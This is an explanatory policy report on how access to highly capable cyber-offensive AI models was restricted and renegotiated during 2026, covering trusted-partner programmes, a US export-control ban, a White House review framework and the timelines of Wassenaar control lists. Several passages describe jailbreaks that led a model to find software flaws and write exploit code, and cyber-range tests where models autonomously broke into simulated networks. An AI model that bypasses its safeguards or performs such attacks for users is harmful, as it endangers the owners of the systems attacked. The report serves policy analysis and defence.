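# Designing AI access restrictions that must be renegotiated with each new model

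## What is an access-restriction regime, and why does each new model reopen it?

An access-restriction regime is a set of rules, formal or informal, for who may use a given AI model and on what conditions. A company can set one alone by choosing its customers. A government can impose one by law, and a group of governments can agree on one by treaty.

Such regimes became widely known on 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), and on 2 June it offered access to roughly 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic meant the arrangement to be temporary. It wanted to release models of this class to ordinary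 users once it had better safeguards, and it expected AI abilities to advance substantially within a few months.

The question of access soon came up again with newer models. A model generation here means a new model, or a major update, whose abilities differ enough from the last to reopen that question. Generations now arrive within months of each other, but rules that several parties must agree on usually take longer.

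### Who holds the weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model without its developer. Most users instead have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet and receive answers while the developer keeps the weights. Mythos Preview's partners had hosted access through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With hosted access, the developer keeps control after the sale and can close an account, log what a customer does or change which requests the model will refuse.

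An open-weight model offers no such control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that a developer releases for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall the copies. The technology news site The Decoder reported that users can also easily bypass the safeguards on open models because no one controls access.

Hosted access also lets a developer treat its customers differently. An access tier is a class of users who get the same model with the same safeguards and conditions. Two tiers may use identical weights but differ in how readily the model refuses and in their classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Since 6 October 2026 Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers, with reduced blocking for those who qualify. Similarly, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026),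 OpenAI offers only a smaller group of approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals on hacking, and it still monitors them. A trusted partner is an organisation with this kind of approval to use a restricted model before the public does, or instead of the public.

A developer can loosen a tier in March and tighten it again in April. It can release weights only once.

### Licences, control lists and treaty parties

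Export controls are an older way for governments to restrict technology. Goods, software and technology on a control list need a licence before export. A licensing office decides who gets a licence, which is permission to export a listed item, usually to a named recipient and often with conditions on its use. The US government has now used export-control powers on AI models themselves, issuing a directive, which Anthropic made public, to suspend all access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

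A treaty party is a state that has formally accepted a treaty's obligations and for which the treaty is in force. Many treaties require a state to ratify them after signing before it can become a party.

The most relevant difference between the instruments is who can change them. A developer can change its own access tiers at any time. A government can amend its own control list, but if it has promised to keep that list consistent with its allies' lists, it must persuade them too. New treaty obligations normally require some form of consent from the parties, some of which may delay or refuse.

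### The danger changes

The most direct reason to revise access terms for a new generation of models is that the risks have changed. The best public record of these changes comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help.

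In April, AISI used a cyber range named The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, the range had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

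*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a simulated industrial control system that the first version had failed to solve. The model's name had not changed, so a regime that reviews access only when a new product name appears would have missed the improvement.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the work took five months, that the security firm SpecterOps helped, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route left for models to find, so a model had to discover a way in that the builders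 had not put there.

AISI published the outcome on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

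The test had limits, which Thesis9 sets out in some detail:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials.
- Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching it, so the test cannot show whether a model would escape notice.
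- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That left fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

AISI nevertheless regards the result as a lower bound on what these models can do. Measuring performance without safeguards is useful for designing access rules because it is closer to the capability someone would have if they stole the weights. It also indicates what a developer gives a favoured tier of users when it relaxes refusals for them.

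AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, but it publishes a general measure of growth called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Newer models then exceeded the faster projection too.

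Access conditions written for one danger may not suit the next. While a model can break into only poorly maintained networks, much of the remedy is ordinary security practice, such as installing updates promptly and using strong access controls. Once a model can break into networks that follow these practices, choosing and supervising its users becomes far more important.

### Old abilities spread

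The restriction on an older model protects less and less as the model's abilities become available elsewhere. The diffusion lag is the time from when an ability first appears in a restricted model to when it becomes available outside the restriction.

Rival developers can end the lag by releasing their own hosted models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. By the summer, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished it, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute, and the two most reliable succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Their developers could still monitor their customers and cut them off. NIST then found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. NIST released its evaluation on 23 July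 and updated it on 12 August, so a much less reliable form of an ability that Anthropic had restricted on 7 April was available to download little more than four months later.

One range is weak evidence for a general lag, and broader measurements disagree. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a composite index and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a proprietary model that was 93 days old. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has not closed steadily. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.

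*Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag behind the frontier of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May gap equalled 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber abilities alone, the lag was longer, at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI found a gap of four to five months on narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations.

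The choice of test accounts for some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so public tests probably understate the gap.

Raschka measures the lag from the date a proprietary model of equal score goes on public sale, and notes that laboratories may have reached that score earlier in private. Some of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it. If the lag is measured from the first restricted use instead, it is longer than the published figures by the time between that use and public sale. For cyber abilities, four to seven months is a reasonable working range, with a good chance that the true figure for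 a restricted model is near the top of that range or above it.

Open-weight models can already do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Once anyone can download a model with abilities like these for free, restricting an older hosted model of similar strength mostly inconveniences the people who obey the restriction.

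### Membership changes in value

A trusted partner gets time with a model that others lack. This access becomes less valuable as public models catch up, and much more valuable when a stronger restricted model appears, provided that the partner's approval carries over. So with each release, partners have a reason to ask for the new model on the old terms, and outsiders have a stronger reason to ask for access. Demand could be very large. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools.

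Anthropic's October tiers settle part of this in advance. Each tier covers the company's most capable current models and new models as they arrive, so members keep their access across generations without renegotiating it. But this also extends approvals to models whose abilities nobody has yet measured. If the next model is much more dangerous, the company must either honour its promise of access or reopen it.

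### What a slow rule is worth

Delays in revising an access restriction shorten the useful life of the new rule. Let T be the revision time, from proposing a rule change to its taking effect. Let g be the interval between model generations, and L the diffusion lag, from an ability's appearance in a restricted model to its availability outside the restriction. If someone proposes a rule on the day the ability appears, the rule takes effect T/g generations later and has a useful life of about L − T. Any delay before the proposal shortens that useful life by the same amount. If T is longer than L, the rule has no useful life even when it is proposed on the first day.

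The value of g can be estimated from Anthropic's releases. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Raschka's day counts put the release of Claude Fable 5 at 9 June and Claude Fable 5.1 at 1 September, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Fable is the line on public sale, and Mythos is the restricted line with matching version numbers, so the Fable dates serve as a stand-in for the Mythos dates. The only firm evidence for the date of Mythos 5.1 is that it was in Anthropic's access programme by 6 October. If the two lines were released together, the gaps were 63 days, 84 days and between two and three months, averaging about two and a half months.

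If revision takes 12 months, T/g is 12 divided by 2.5, or 4.8. A rule proposed for Mythos Preview in April 2026 would take effect in April 2027, with four later generations already in use and a fifth nearly due. A step from 5 to 5.1 may be too small to count as a generation. If we count only the leap from The Last Ones in April to Zero Energy in November, g is about seven months, and the rule is still 1.7 generations late.

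Anthropic's own forecast provides an estimate of L. On 2 June, it expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. A 12-month revision that began that day would end just as the forecast window closed, so L − T would be between minus six months and zero. Counting both L and T from the April announcement instead adds nearly two months to L, which would give the rule about two months of use at best.

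The table gives the useful life, in months, for several estimates of the lag and three revision times.

| Estimate of L | L | T = 12 | T = 6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability (Raschka, December) | 3 | none | none | 2 |
| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI, May) | 4 | none | none | 3 |
| Open-weight models, cyber ability (Epoch AI, October) | 6–7 | none | 0–1 | 5–6 |
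| Rival companies reach Mythos's class (Anthropic, June) | 6–12 | none | 0–6 | 5–11 |

The six-month column also roughly matches the average delay when a body can change its rules on only one date a year. Depending on when a new ability appears, the next such date could be anywhere from a few days to a full year away. The average is six months, not counting time for drafting and argument.

Lateness in generations and loss of useful life need different remedies. Careful drafting can fix much of the lateness, because a rule that covers every model above a measured level of ability, rather than named products, also applies to later generations. Once an ability is available elsewhere, only a shorter T or a longer L can restore useful life. A regime has some influence over L because rivals cannot copy weights that stay secure or train on the answers of a model they cannot query.

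How long a restriction needs to remain useful depends on what the members do with the time. By 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, so even a short head start was worth having. By then, finding flaws was quicker than verifying, disclosing and patching them, which Anthropic described as the bottleneck. A restriction meant to protect defenders therefore has to last until the patches reach the people who run the software.

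## What happened when access to the strongest models was restricted in 2026?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government changed the terms of access to the strongest models more than a dozen times. Anthropic made the first decisions alone. By late June the government was approving customers for both companies, and by November each company was again announcing its own terms.

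### Anthropic picks its partners

From 7 April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The only basis for this restriction was the company's right to choose its customers. Anthropic named 12 organisations at the start: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others also got access.

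Partners could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners would share information and good practice with each other as far as they could.

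Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and which flaws partners had fixed. This was the only deadline in the announcement, and it did not apply to the access itself. Anthropic expected the work to continue for many months and thought an independent body might eventually take it over.

OpenAI already had its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which the news site Parameter reported had started in February and required strict identity checks. On 14 April, OpenAI let customers in its highest tiers request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI restricted only this more permissive version, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely. In June, Anthropic adopted a similar split between public and restricted versions.

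### The White House objects, then issues an order

Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relayed reports in the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Officials worried about computing capacity and security. AI Law Wiki dates the objection to 30 April.

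The White House's objection was informal and delayed the expansion only briefly. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, twice the number the White House had opposed adding. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. They included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

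On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos Preview alone could therefore no longer contain the risk. The article also reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, the day of the Glasswing expansion. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could do three things:

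- ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a label that depends on a classified test of cyber abilities;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that would get early access.

The order's text places the 30 days before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although press reports often described them as a review before public release. A developer that uses the full period therefore keeps the model from the partners who would use it for defence while officials test it. If the diffusion lag for cyber abilities is four to seven months, 30 days is between a seventh and a quarter of the time defenders have.

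The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. However, it leaves the existing legal powers of government departments intact, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, offered it to a small group of Glasswing partners as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. The company also planned a broader trusted-access programme for Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

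Anthropic had said in April that it would reopen the terms when safeguards improved, and the company itself judged when they were good enough. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it released Fable 5. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours.

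Both models were available for three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

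Anthropic's other models stayed available. Its account of the directive mentions no end date and no condition for lifting the ban.

### Two accounts of the evidence

The administration cited national security as its reason. It feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or prompt them in ways that bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, which was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

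Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. On 12 June it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen were minor, already known and ones that other public models could find. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

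This conclusion obviously served Anthropic's interests, but it had some outside support. Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. The Associated Press reported his remarks in a story that AsiaOne published as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

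The government's public case was much less specific. After the ban ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Bove also cited a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted.

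Anthropic's account of what this jailbreak could do is better supported, because it names other models that could do the same. But it does not fully answer the government's worry, since someone who finds one way past a safeguard may later find a more serious one. Anthropic itself expects that people will eventually find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The two sides mainly disagreed over whether a narrow bypass justifies recalling a model. Anthropic argued that this standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. No agreed scale of severity existed that could have settled the matter.

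### The ban ends in two steps

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but it came back first, probably because the government could approve its users by name.

Glasswing admitted members in more than 15 countries in June, but on 30 June its newest model was available only to American organisations. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other domestic and international partners.

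The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocked a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the ban ended:

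- **Early access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, chosen government bodies would get expanded access before broad release, and could test both the model and its safeguards.
- **Faster warnings.** Anthropic would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- **Joint research.** It would set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing.
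- **A common standard.** It would work with the government and other companies towards voluntary security and evaluation standards for the whole industry.

Anthropic listed no matching government promise about notice, evidence or time limits for any future ban. It did call for regulation to apply equally to all frontier developers.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure.

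### GPT-5.6 Sol goes to approved customers first

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such advance request to an American AI company. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to a source quoted by Axios, officials acted because the model had abilities like those of Mythos, and Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve it first.

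OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold but could pose unforeseen risks, especially when people combined it with other tools. The company did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were deciding access company by company, without a law or a set process.

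OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the general launch was set for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Axios had reported that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives.

The White House rejected that description. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the executive order's bar on mandatory licensing and said any testing was voluntary.

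### Who chose the partners in July?

A week later, the dispute moved from releases to the choice of partners. CNBC reported on 17 July that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration was dictating which organisations could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. Constantin linked the change to Gold Eagle, a programme that Anthropic has described as a coordinated effort to fix software flaws.

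An official again replied that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful AI Models*. This does not directly contradict the CNBC report, because a company may be free to decide when to release a model while the government has a strong say in who gets it early. The executive order provides for officials and developers to select trusted partners together.

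It is harder to judge whether the companies' participation was really voluntary. Neither needed a licence, but both had just seen the government take Anthropic's best models off the market in an evening, so a request from the White House may have seemed almost like an order.

### An unpublished framework

The executive order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that the administration had invited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to review the completed framework on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to CBS News, the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September.

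Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* on the contents reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

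The framework excludes open-weight models, so officials do not review the models whose release is hardest to undo. It was also unclear which trusted partners would get early access, and whether they could include foreign governments. Companies not invited to the meetings could not tell what the framework would require of them.

### OpenAI slows Astra by its own rules

The next restriction came from a developer's own safety policy. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's preparedness framework, first published in 2023, sets the safeguards required at each level of capability. Under that framework, OpenAI had to slow development until the safeguards were in place. It voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

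On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The government also reviewed Astra before release. Altman called the review a "productive process" in an interview covered by Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

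OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of "alpha testers" got the model's full cyber abilities. The group included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI planned to add more users through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model helped defenders without too much risk of misuse.

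The restrictions did not closely match the models' measured danger, because access also depended on the state of the safeguards and on politics at the time. OpenAI had judged Sol to be below its risk threshold, but at first only about 20 approved customers could use it. OpenAI later released Astra broadly, even though it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as much harder to jailbreak than Sol, and OpenAI had added monitoring for harmful behaviour by the model. The government had also had two more months to settle its review process.

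### Standing programmes replace Glasswing

Anthropic meanwhile looked for ways to let more defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. On 21 August it began using Mythos 5 for scans in Claude Security, a product that checks customers' code for flaws and suggests fixes. Customers receive the findings but cannot prompt Mythos 5 themselves, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans to build the model into other companies' security products in the same way.

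Under this arrangement, a hospital could get fixes from Mythos 5 through its security supplier without having to qualify as a trusted partner. The arrangement works best for narrow tasks with predictable outputs, and is much less useful to a security team that needs to investigate an unfamiliar attack. Anthropic was therefore still working with the US government to expand direct access through Glasswing for organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

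On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of its three-tier Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing had begun six months earlier as a one-off project with chosen partners, and it was now part of a standing programme with an application process. Anthropic had proposed on 2 June to give more organisations Mythos-class abilities through this programme. The change took 126 days from that proposal, even though Anthropic ran the programme itself.

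The existing terms mostly stayed in place for the November models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices both at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

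OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and software developers could use it from the first day. Approved security users could get a version with fewer refusals. The ordinary version was already on sale when AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks later, so preventing misuse depended mostly on the safeguards, rather than on limiting access to a short list of customers as in April.

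### Anthropic pauses general releases

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that ending the pause depends on better filters against misuse. Anthropic could start the pause, and can end it, without the agreement of a regulator or another company.

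Amodei also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay is separate from the access restrictions because it affects when a model will exist rather than who may use it. Customers can still use Anthropic's current models. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

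Anthropic can still give a new model to trusted partners during a pause on general release. If it does, the gap between approved organisations and everyone else will widen again, as it did in April. Amodei also wants the law to impose similar limits on all developers by blocking the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security improve too.

### How long each change took

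Restrictions usually took effect much faster than they ended. The June ban applied within hours, and Anthropic had already paused general releases by the time it announced the pause. Each step that widened access took between 13 and 126 days. These changes each required agreement from at most one company and one government, so a larger group would probably need longer.

The table shows the number of days from the event named in the last column. The true number is higher where a company proposed a change privately before announcing it.

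| Date (2026) | Model | Who decided | Change | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Access for about 50 organisations and no public release | Starting terms |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI | A more permissive model for the highest tiers of verified users | 7, from the Glasswing launch |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, after talks with the US government | About 150 more organisations | 33, from the White House objection |
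| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for some Glasswing partners | 63, from the Glasswing launch |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Ban on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to suspend all access | Same day; 3 from release |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | US government | Return for more than 100 US organisations | 14, from the ban |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the White House's request | First release to about 20 approved customers | 1, from the first report of the request |
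| 1 July | Fable 5 | US government, then Anthropic | Return for users worldwide | 19, from the ban |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, after government review | General release | 13, from the limited release |
| 4 August | Closed frontier models | White House | Completed framework for voluntary review of up to 30 days | 63, from the executive order |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Security scans for business customers without direct use of the model | 73, from the model's release |
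| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, after government review | Phased release, with full cyber abilities for a small group | 27, from the report of the slowdown |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and later models | Anthropic | Transfer of Glasswing members to a three-tier programme | 126, from the June proposal |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 by application | None; existing programmes applied |
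| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Immediate access for subscribers and developers | None; available at launch |
| 30 November | New Anthropic frontier models | Anthropic | Pause on general release | None; in force when announced |

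## How are export-control lists updated, and how long does it take?

The June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect within hours because the US government acted alone and wrote to a single company. Most export controls take much longer because a group of governments must first agree what to put on a shared control list, and each government then changes its own rules to match.

The main shared lists belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of more than 40 states formed in 1996. One list covers weapons, and the other covers dual-use goods and technologies, such as computers and chips, which have both civilian and military uses.

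### Four steps to a new list entry

A change begins with a written proposal from a member state. According to Expertise France, the French government's technical cooperation agency, the proposal must set out the current text, the new wording and the reasons for the change. It must also explain how easily governments could control the item and how the change relates to other export-control groups.

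Specialists from the member states then examine the proposal in the Experts Group. They exchange written questions and answers, debate the text, vote informally in June and hold a final vote in September. The proposing state can withdraw its proposal at any time.

The third step is the plenary, the annual meeting where the Wassenaar Arrangement makes its overall decisions, usually in December. The plenary decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a change. Many proposals fail at this step or earlier. In 2019, members agreed on about 52% of the 102 proposals they made.

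Finally, each state has to change its own law. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the lists as politically but not legally binding, so a new entry has no force against exporters until a government adopts it. In the United States this is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its recent record is uneven:

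- Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) took effect on 20 September 2016, about 9 months after the plenary.
- Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) took effect on 11 September 2020, 21 months after the plenary.
- It applied some of the December 2021 decisions in August 2022, after 8 months. The rest followed in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), after 14 months.
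- It published *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) on 18 October 2023, between 10 and 11 months after the plenary.

At that pace, a change that passed its informal vote in June would become US law 14 to 27 months later. An ability that appeared in July would probably have to wait for the following year's round. Such delays are tolerable for submarine parts or metal powders, which change slowly, but they are far longer than the diffusion lag for AI cyber abilities.

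### Russia's objections and the ways round them

Russia is a member of Wassenaar. Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, agreement has been harder to reach and updates have slowed, but some additions have still been made. The Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on its work in 2024 includes new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing. Mondaq's *The UK continues to expand its controls on emerging technologies* therefore overstates the problem when it says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list since the invasion.

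Russia and COVID both caused delay. Because of the pandemic, the Wassenaar Arrangement held no plenary between 2019 and the meeting of November and December 2022, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), although members still agreed some list changes in that period.

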